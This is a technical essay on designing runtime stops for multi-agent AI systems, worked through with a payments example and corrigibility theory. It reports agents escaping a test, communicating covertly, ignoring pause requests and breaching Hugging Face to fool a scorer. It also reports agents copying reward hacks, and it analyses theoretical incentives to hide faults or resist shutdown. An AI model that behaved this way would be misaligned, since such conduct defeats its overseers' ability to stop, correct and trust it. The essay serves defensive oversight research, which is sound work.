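The separation adds code, servers and delay. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) says controls inside the agent's own program are enough when the agent can take only a few fixed actions, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will need proof of what it did. The payments system doesn't meet these conditions because it deals with a bank and with suppliers who may dispute what it paid.

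### Stops that need no operator

An automatic trigger can stop an agent before anyone notices a problem. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, retells the story of four research agents that ran for eleven days while every health check showed normal operation. Two of them were sending each other messages in a loop, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. If spending was steady, it came to about $4,300 a day, and a daily cap of $500 would have stopped the agents in under three hours.

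Hemingway then built a simulated agent that called a paid tool five times a second and never finished. He tried several controls on it, including an external flag, a spending ceiling and a 50-step limit. The step limit would end the loop after about ten seconds. He presents the code as an illustration, so it shows how such controls work but not how reliable they are.

These triggers catch different failures. A spending cap limits total spending, and a rate limit restricts how many actions the agent can take in a given time. A circuit breaker stops the work when a warning sign, such as repeated errors or identical requests, crosses a threshold.

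In the payments system, a rate limit of 30 payments a minute would never interfere with the normal 24. If a fault made the sub-agents pay ten times as fast, the limit would hold them to 60,000 euros a minute instead of 480,000. It would do nothing about forged invoices that arrive at the normal rate. The 50,000-euro cap on first-time accounts deals with those.

The gateway should keep these counts. If each of the four sub-agents ran in its own copy of the harness and counted only its own payments, together they could send about 200,000 euros to new accounts before every cap tripped. A count that the harness keeps in memory might also reset when someone restarts the harness.

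### When the stop service itself fails

The gateway has to check whether someone has ordered a stop, and the service that holds this information can fail. If it does, a gateway that fails closed refuses every request. One that fails open lets requests through, so nobody can stop the agents until the service recovers.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* favours failing closed, because a control that fails open works only when nothing else is wrong. But failing closed means that every outage of the stop service also halts legitimate work, so the service must be as dependable as the most critical system it controls.

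Suppose the stop service for the payments system works 99.9% of the time, which leaves it down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Failing closed would delay about 1,040 payments, most of which can wait. Failing open would avoid the delay, but forged invoices that arrived during the outage could cost 48,000 euros a minute, and nobody could stop the payments. Failing closed is better here, but an agent that supports medical treatment would also need a fallback, such as a simpler device or a person who takes over.

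The default is easy to get wrong. Hemingway recommends failing closed, but the code in his first experiment treats a missing stop flag as permission to continue.

A permission that expires, which is Petrie's dead man's switch on a scale of seconds, can reduce the disruption caused by failing closed. The stop service could give the gateway permission to make payments for 20 seconds at a time and renew it every 5 seconds. An outage shorter than 15 seconds would then not interrupt payments. If a stop order failed to reach the gateway, the service would still stop renewing the permission, so the gateway would send at most 8 more payments.

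An expiring permission doesn't help if the gateway is faulty, so the deployer needs a second way to stop the payments. If each of two channels failed once in 100 attempts, and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000. But if the operator had to log in to both through the same service, and that service failed once in 200 attempts, both would fail at least once in 200. The second channel should therefore use a different machine, network connection and login service.

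### Incidents that have already spread

In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) argues that the kill switch is "dead" but containment is still viable. The case for this view is that a switch works only in places its owner controls. Once an agent has copied itself, stolen credentials or reached other companies' machines, no single owner can stop all of it.

Perez describes an incident in July 2026 that supports the objection. About 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, even a perfect off-switch at OpenAI would have been little use to Hugging Face. Feldgoise and colleagues also expect that stopping an agent that escapes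 unnoticed may require several broad interventions and more coordination between the owners of those interventions. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

Containment limits what an agent can reach before anyone notices a problem, whereas a stop ends harmful activity once someone has noticed. A stop can therefore be valuable even after containment has failed, as it was with the WannaCry malware. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because someone had activated its kill switch.

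Containment also makes stopping easier. If the payment agents can reach the bank only through the gateway, closing the gateway stops every new payment. Otherwise, someone also has to find and close every other connection the agents can open. Smith's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on an off-switch alone, but it doesn't show that a contained system needs no off-switch.

### Two places for the payments system

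For the payments system, the gateway is the best place for the main stop. The deployer controls the gateway, and a stop there acts within a second or two and can hold new payments while the bank's responses to earlier ones come back. It also catches requests from all four sub-agents, provided only the gateway holds the bank credential. The gateway adds a millisecond's delay, which hardly matters when payments leave 2.5 seconds apart.

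The second stop should be at the bank, which can refuse the credential even if the gateway is faulty or compromised. Staff need a way to order the refusal without going through the gateway, such as a separate login to the bank's portal. The deployer must also agree with the bank beforehand on whom to contact at night and how quickly the bank will act.

Suppose the bank takes 15 seconds to revoke a credential. If staff first wait 20 seconds to see whether the gateway has worked, and it hasn't, payments continue for 35 seconds and 14 go out. That meets the 60-second limit but exceeds the limit of 12 payments. The emergency button should therefore start both stops. The gateway closes at once, and a separate machine sends the revocation ten seconds later. The delay leaves time to collect the bank's outstanding responses. Even if the gateway fails completely, the credential stops working after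 25 seconds and at most 10 payments go out.

Staff still have to cancel any payments scheduled at the bank, and they need a second, read-only credential to check which payments went through. If they suspect that an attacker controls the harness, they should also shut down its host, first copying the logs to another machine if there is time.

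## Stopping a system of many agents

Closing the gateway and revoking the bank credential stop the payments, but the payment agents keep running. They may go on emailing suppliers, starting other agents and preparing requests for when the gateway reopens. Halting the orchestrator, which hands out the work, only prevents new assignments.

### What the orchestrator leaves behind

Suppose an operator ends the orchestrator's program at 17:00. The four sub-agents run in their own copies of the harness, so they carry on with the invoices they already have. The next free sub-agent can still pick up a message left in a queue. The bank still holds a batch scheduled for the evening. The hosting software may treat the missing orchestrator as a crash and start a new copy. A sub-agent that received a one-hour credential for a supplier's website at 16:55 can use it until 17:55.

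*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a task can still cause new effects after it appears to have stopped. A controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the task's original token and sees the local program exit. The controller's observations are accurate, but a queue had already accepted a message from the task, and a worker on another machine can still act on it.

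Common software for connecting agents leaves this problem to the operator. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several such products. Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents from different companies exchange tasks, has no command to cancel all tasks at once. The operator can only cancel them one at a time, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after the operator cancels their joint task. Khan's tests showed that an action can take effect after a cancellation even within a single program.

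### A register, limits and an order of cancellation

Operators can't reliably stop agents they don't know about. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider future networks of agents that might together reach a general intelligence none of them has alone. They argue that overseers must be able to interrupt the distributed work as well as each agent, which requires tracking every process that an agent has started or delegated. The paper is a proposal without experiments. Even a system of five payment agents already needs the same tracking.

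The register should list every agent, queued message, scheduled job and credential, along with whatever started it. The harness should write each entry before it starts the item, because a crash between starting an agent and recording it could leave an unlisted agent running. Each agent also needs an identity that no other agent can use.

Agents can also drop out of contact. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), each agent regularly sends a signal called a heartbeat, and the server marks the agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, that takes 25 seconds. An unreachable agent may have crashed, or it may still be working behind a broken connection, so staff should assume it is running until they have checked.

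Limits on delegation keep the register manageable. If every agent may start four others, three levels of delegation can produce 85 agents, including the orchestrator. Allowing only one level keeps the total at 5. A depth limit doesn't help if one agent can start hundreds of others directly, so the deployer should also cap the total number of agents.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, also restricts what an agent can pass on. A sub-agent's permissions, budget and expiry time must stay within those of its parent, the agent that started it. The combined budgets of sub-agents working in parallel must not exceed what the parent has left. Under this rule, the orchestrator could divide the 50,000-euro hourly cap on first-time accounts into four allowances of 12,500 euros. Together, the sub-agents could then never exceed the cap, although one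 might run out while another had money left.

With a complete register, a stop can pass down the tree from the orchestrator to the last agent. The order matters, because an orchestrator that loses a sub-agent may start a replacement. Adapted from Zhu and Wang's protocol, the sequence for the payments system would be:

1. The stop service marks the job as stopped. From then on, nothing in the job can start an agent or obtain a new permission.
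2. Every service through which the agents act, such as the gateway and the email server, puts up a barrier against requests from the stopped job.
3. The harness cancels the orchestrator, then the sub-agents, then any agents below them. It also withdraws their open requests for human approval, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends, so that nobody approves a payment for a job that has ended.
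4. Staff check every entry in the register and match each message sent with a record of its arrival or rejection.

The barriers are essential. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went ahead in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew its authority. The action failed in both runs that added a barrier. The tests were small and used no real outside services, so they support the protocol's logic but don't show how it would perform in a live system.

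Zhu and Wang's protocol reports one of three results: stopped, not stopped or unknown. They prove that no check can determine whether a system has stopped if an outside service can neither reveal its pending work nor block it. If another company's agent verifies tax numbers for the payments system and doesn't reveal its pending work, staff should record the agent's status as unknown. They shouldn't change that to "stopped" merely because nothing has happened for an hour.

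A stop can also shut down more than it should. *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing authority from agents, requires an agent to stay active if it has a second valid source of authority. For example, a sub-agent that also handles refunds for another department would lose only its payments work. This suits a planned shutdown. In an emergency, when nobody knows which agents to trust, stopping too much usually does less harm than stopping too little, even if it delays some refunds.

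### Leases

A cancellation message may never reach an agent if the message gets lost or the connection is broken. A lease still works in that case because it is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. The gateway's 20-second permission was one example, and the deployer can give every agent its own lease. Either the harness or the service that receives the request has to check the lease before each action.

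How long a lease-based stop takes depends on who renews the leases. Suppose each lease lasts 30 seconds, and the longest action that nobody can interrupt, such as uploading a batch of payments, takes 20 seconds. The orchestrator renews its lease from the stop service, each sub-agent renews from the orchestrator, and a helper that a sub-agent has started renews from that sub-agent. That makes three links. In the worst case, the operator orders the stop just after the orchestrator has renewed:

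| Seconds after the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The orchestrator's lease has 30 seconds left |
| Just before 30 | The orchestrator renews the sub-agent's lease until 60 |
| Just before 60 | The sub-agent renews the helper's lease until 90 |
| Just before 90 | The helper starts a 20-second upload |
| 110 | The upload ends |

The general formula for such a chain is:

worst case = number of links × length of lease + longest uninterruptible action

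The worst case here is 3 × 30 + 20 = 110 seconds. If every agent renews directly from the central stop service, there is only one link, so the worst case is 30 + 20 = 50 seconds. Only the central arrangement meets the deployer's 60-second limit.

However, it doesn't meet the limit of 12 payments. At the normal rate, 20 payments could leave in 50 seconds, compared with 44 in 110 seconds. Shortening the lease to 10 seconds would reduce the worst case to 30 seconds and 12 payments. A working gateway would stop the payments much sooner, so the leases are mainly useful when the gateway fails and for actions that don't pass through it.

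Some systems need a chain because the lower agents can't reach a central service. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Deochake's design, in which agents need regular proof that their parent is still live. This limits how long an agent can outlast its parent, if the design's assumptions about timing and keys hold.

A chain can also meet the 60-second limit by following *AOS*'s rule that no lease may outlast the one above it. In the example, the sub-agent's and helper's leases would then end with the orchestrator's, and the worst case would fall from 110 seconds to 50. But the lower agents would have less time to spare. If every agent renewed every 10 seconds, the helper's lease could run out just as its next renewal was due, so a brief delay would halt legitimate work. Renewing every 5 seconds would leave the helper at least 15 seconds to spare.

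Leases can't cancel an order the bank has already accepted. They also depend on accurate clocks, since a clock that runs 10% slow stretches a 30-second lease to about 33 seconds.

### Recording and undoing half-finished work

After a stop, staff need to know how far the agents had got with their joint work. If staff copy each agent's records in turn while messages are still moving, the copies can be inaccurate when put together. Suppose the orchestrator sends an invoice to a sub-agent during the copying. If staff copy the sub-agent's records before the invoice arrives and the orchestrator's records after the invoice has left, the invoice appears in neither copy, and the supplier may never get paid. If they copy the orchestrator's records before the invoice leaves and the sub-agent's records after it arrives, the invoice appears in both copies, and the agents may pay it twice after a restart.

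Chandy and Lamport published a solution in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), and Zhu and Wang apply the same lesson to agents. The method produces a consistent snapshot while the system keeps running:

1. One program records its own state, then sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections before any other message.
2. When another program receives its first marker, it records its own state and sends markers along its own outgoing connections.
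3. That program then records any messages that arrive on its other incoming connections until a marker has arrived on each. Those messages were in transit.

Every message that the combined record shows as received also appears as sent, and the record includes messages in transit. The method assumes that messages on each connection arrive in order and none go missing. The bank won't send markers, so staff still have to compare the snapshot with the bank's list of payments. With only five agents, it is simpler to put up the barriers, wait for the queues to empty and copy the records. Regular snapshots are more useful for a large system, or as a place to restart from if a machine fails without warning.

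After stopping the agents, staff may have to undo work that several of them shared. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) proposes dividing a long transaction into smaller ones and pairing each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. If the work stops partway, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed parts in reverse order.

Suppose one sub-agent registers a new supplier, a second reserves 2,000 euros from a budget and a third pays a deposit. If someone stops the system after the deposit, staff first recover the money, then release the reservation and finally deactivate the supplier's record. Releasing the reservation first would let another agent spend money the company hadn't yet recovered.

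The designer should put any step that nobody can offset as late as possible, because until that step runs, everything before it can still be unwound. Compensations need their own program and credential, since the stop has disabled the agents'. A compensation can fail, for example if the supplier refuses the refund, so the program has to be able to retry without doing the same thing twice, and a person has to take over if the retries don't work.

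Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to resume work when a stop proves unnecessary. They propose automatic circuit breakers for markets of agents, ranging from limits on a few fast agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if needed, contained it.

Resuming the payments system is also risky. If the gateway merely held requests for ten minutes while the sub-agents kept working, 240 payments worth 480,000 euros would be waiting when it reopened. Staff should clear that queue, rebuild the list of unpaid invoices from the reconciled record, and restart with one sub-agent at a low rate.

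The agents also need an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a fault in which a stop closed a request for approval, but the harness reported this to the model as a person's denial, with an instruction not to retry. After a restart, such an agent might abandon an invoice that nobody had rejected. Agents that learn from being interrupted raise a separate problem, which El Mhamdi and colleagues have studied in groups of learners.

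### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An orchestrator and its sub-agents form a tree that the deployer designed. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, however, OpenAI had to stop agents that had formed a group it never intended. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate through a shared internal service.

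*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents involved, about 1,200 in all, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 700 that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer.

These dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
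|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's responders find agents using a shared service as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
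| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version of the model |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff contained the intrusion by closing the vulnerabilities, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking credentials. Perez's figure of four days for tracing the source covers the time from this disclosure to 20 July. The tracing took a week if counted from the end of the intrusion on 13 July.

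The attack also continued after its main coordinators had stopped. One agent had become a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided and passed on. Wijk and colleagues found that all the main coordinators they identified had finished running by the morning of 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, more than a day later, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

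A register of which program started which agent would have missed these relationships, because the agents recruited one another. No one could have relied on the agents to pass on a stop, either. They used words such as "HOLD" and "STOP" to coordinate and sometimes obeyed them, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's complaint that others had ignored its requests to pause. Some agents had also arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs ended.

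OpenAI first tried to stop the agents on 5 July by removing the message board and the agents' credentials, but it restarted the tests before the responsible leaders understood that agents had been cooperating. The agents resumed communicating a day later. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. To end the activity, OpenAI had to stop the test, the shared service and every version of the model, and it didn't find the last version until 29 July.

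The evidence is stronger for the agents' behaviour than for OpenAI's response. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they focused on 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's investigation or its remedies, so the account of the shutdown is OpenAI's own. The models also ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often released agents would do the same.

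The deployer of the payments system should be able to stop agents by model, shared service or credential, as well as by position in the tree. The deployer should also restrict which agents can write to a shared file or queue, since agents can communicate anywhere they can leave text for one another.

### Why approving each agent doesn't approve the group

Agents can influence one another even without a security breach. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, spreads between agents that share their work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models.

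Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit a particular test, and to report any task the agent couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating, while submitting correct code that failed it or reporting the problem was honest.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams of 4 or 16, which shared a record of everyone's submissions from the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, before the record contained anything, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat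 also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An assessor who tested these agents one at a time would therefore have seen a problem in 7% of cases and missed most of the risk. The same model, with the same rule against cheating, behaved very differently once it had access to what the automated check had accepted from other agents.

Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop other agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the record, 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An honest agent's warning worked better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

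Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating didn't always persist.

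The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on a single OpenAI model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. It is unknown how often such cheating starts and spreads among agents that pay invoices.

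It could, though. Suppose that payments above 5,000 euros need a person's approval, and one sub-agent splits a 9,000-euro invoice into two payments of 4,500. The harness checks only the amount of each payment, so it marks both as accepted in the shared record, where the other three sub-agents can see them. Isolating the first sub-agent would leave its example in the record. Staff would also have to remove the entry from the agents' view, keep a copy for the investigation and correct the rule that let the payments through.

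Replacing the agents may also help. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. After a stop caused by misconduct, it is therefore safer to start new agents with a cleaned record than to resume the old conversations.

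An assessor should test the orchestrator and all four sub-agents together, with the shared record they will use in practice. The assessor can plant an accepted violation, such as the split invoice, in that record and count how many of the other agents copy it.

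## Judging whether the agent will accept being stopped

The gateway and the bank can halt payments even if the agents don't cooperate. But an agent that accepts a stop can complete its records and cancel its helpers, and one that resists may find a route nobody has blocked. An assessor therefore needs to know how likely the agents are to comply and how much may depend on their compliance.

An agent built to complete a task has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't complete the task once it's off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Most of the theory is about how to remove this reason to resist without making the agent useless. In this literature, saying that an agent "prefers" something means only that the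 agent would choose it.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Interruptions during training change the rewards, so the agent may learn to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, an outdoor box is worth 0.5 on average, less than an indoor one, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

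In their example, an agent can earn 1 per step by moving back and forth between two places, or 0.9 by staying in the first. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If an operator interrupts the agent at least half the time it is in the second place, forcing an action that earns nothing, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if no interruption follows the first. Staying is then worth more, so the agent avoids the place where the operator can interrupt it.

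Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition has three parts: a trigger for the interruption, a substitute behaviour such as standing still, and a probability θ that the agent switches to the substitute once the trigger occurs. After a trigger:

behaviour = θ × substitute behaviour + (1 − θ) × the agent's own behaviour

The agent is safely interruptible if its own behaviour eventually becomes as good as the best behaviour in a world without interruptions. This must hold for every trigger and every substitute, with θ rising to 1. Such an agent accepts interruptions but otherwise acts as if it will never be interrupted again.

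Two standard learning methods differ on this point. Both estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: target = reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: target = reward + γ × value of the next action the agent actually takes

Suppose the discount on future rewards, γ, is 0.9, the current step earns nothing, and the best next action is worth 10, but an operator forces the agent to take one worth 0. Q-learning's target is 9, as it would be without the interruption. Sarsa's target is 0, so the agent learns to avoid whatever it did just before the operator intervened. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by calculating its target from an action the agent would have chosen, instead of the forced one.

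The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps exploring, so θ has to start below 1, which means that the agent sometimes ignores the button. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. That rate may be acceptable in a simulation but not in a live payments system.

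Language-model agents don't fit these proofs well. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent repeatedly visits a limited number of situations. Developers usually train language models with methods that adjust behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible. A released model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so stopping a payment agent on Monday doesn't train it to avoid a stop on Tuesday. But the bias could return if agents keep notes about past interruptions, or if the developer trains the next version on logs and counts stopped runs as failures. An assessor should ask the developer how it scores stopped runs during training.

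### Several learners at once

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that getting agents to accept being stopped is harder when they learn side by side. In its example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their rewards. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam becomes afraid to use his controls even though they still work.

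Payment agents that learned on the job could do something similar. If operators never paused the system during an upload, because a pause would leave the records uncertain, the agents might learn to always keep an upload in progress.

Whether a group is safe depends on what each agent observes. A joint-action learner sees every agent's action and estimates the value of the combination, while an independent learner sees only its own action. Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 when they make the same choice and 0 otherwise, and interruptions push them towards different choices. An independent learner stops getting rewards for its usual choice and can't tell why. A joint-action learner records that mismatched choices get no reward, which is also true without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners keep the safety property if their learning rule doesn't depend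 on the interruptions, and that independent Q-learners lose it.

Independent learners regain the property if a signal marks every step in which someone interrupted any agent and training discards those steps. The proof requires that the decision to interrupt a step doesn't depend on how the step turns out. Operators often break this condition because they stop agents when something has gone wrong. Discarding those steps would remove the failures from the training data and make a bad action look good. Orseau and Armstrong had also warned that deleting interrupted histories can introduce its own bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues left extending the result to neural networks for later work.

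### The off-switch game

An agent could also have a positive reason to leave its off-switch alone. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person it serves. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. It aims only to do what is best for the person, so it values the person's decision as information about whether to act.

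Suppose a robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A second, more confident robot puts the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01. The person knows which value is correct but makes the wrong decision with probability e.

| Robot's choice | Uncertain robot | Confident robot |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 |
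| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who errs at rate e | 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e | 9.9(1 − e) − 0.2e = 9.9 − 10.1e |

If the person never errs, deferring is best for both robots, because the person allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot always gains by leaving the switch to a rational person if it thinks the outcome could be either good or bad.

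The uncertain robot should defer to the person as long as 6 − 14e is above 0, which holds until the person's error rate, e, reaches about 43%. The confident robot should bypass the person once 9.9 − 10.1e falls below 9.7, at an error rate of about 2%. If its confidence rises to 99.9%, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. A more accurate agent therefore has reason to defer only to a more reliable operator.

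Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is:

Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's decision to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

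The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the person's judgement. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The robot defers when Δ is positive. Sometimes it should not defer. For example, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available, so it is a bigger problem for agents with many tools.

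Later work changed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis treats an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. They model a person who makes ordinary mistakes, and prove that the robot will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that person's preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the robot see different facts. Giving either of them more information can then make the robot defer more or less often, so giving the operator better monitoring doesn't always make the robot defer more.

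Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already raised the deeper objection in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers are wrong about what the agent should learn. They imagine an agent that is uncertain how to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the off-switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

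Today's language models aren't built to maximise an operator's benefit under an explicit probability distribution, so the theorem doesn't guarantee how they behave. It does suggest testing them hardest on tasks where the agent has strong evidence that it is right and the operator has a record of false alarms.

### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Their simplest test case is an agent with a shutdown button, and they list five requirements:

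1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent the press.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. Any agent it builds also obeys the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down. In a hypothetical example, finishing a job earns the agent 100 points, and there is a 10% chance that someone will notice a fault and press the shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 point to hide the fault, so that nobody presses the button, or to behave so badly that someone certainly will.

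| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Hide the fault | Provoke a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 99 | 19 |
| 200 | 110 | 99 | 199 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

If the reward for being stopped is too low, the agent does best by hiding the fault, and if it is too high, by provoking a stop. Only a reward exactly equal to the job's expected value removes both incentives, and it no longer does so as soon as that value changes. Soares and colleagues therefore examine Armstrong's technique of utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button.

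Indifference meets the first requirement but fails others. An indifferent agent won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make its sub-agents stoppable, because the adjustment makes up for any value lost in a shutdown. An orchestrator designed this way would skip the stop check in a new sub-agent if writing it took an extra second.

The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange behaviour. Suppose it earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and would build the arm.

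*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes making shutdown an agent's final goal. If such an agent found a way to escape control, it would use its freedom to switch itself off, so the shutdown would serve as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. The agent might manipulate people into stopping it, as in the table's second row, but Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. The approach would still be a poor fit for the payments system, because making forged payments is an effective way to get stopped.

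### Agents without a preference about how long they run

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley extends this work with three theorems. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A patient agent may also give something up now to control the button later. Perez observes that the qualities that make an agent useful can therefore strengthen its incentive to interfere.

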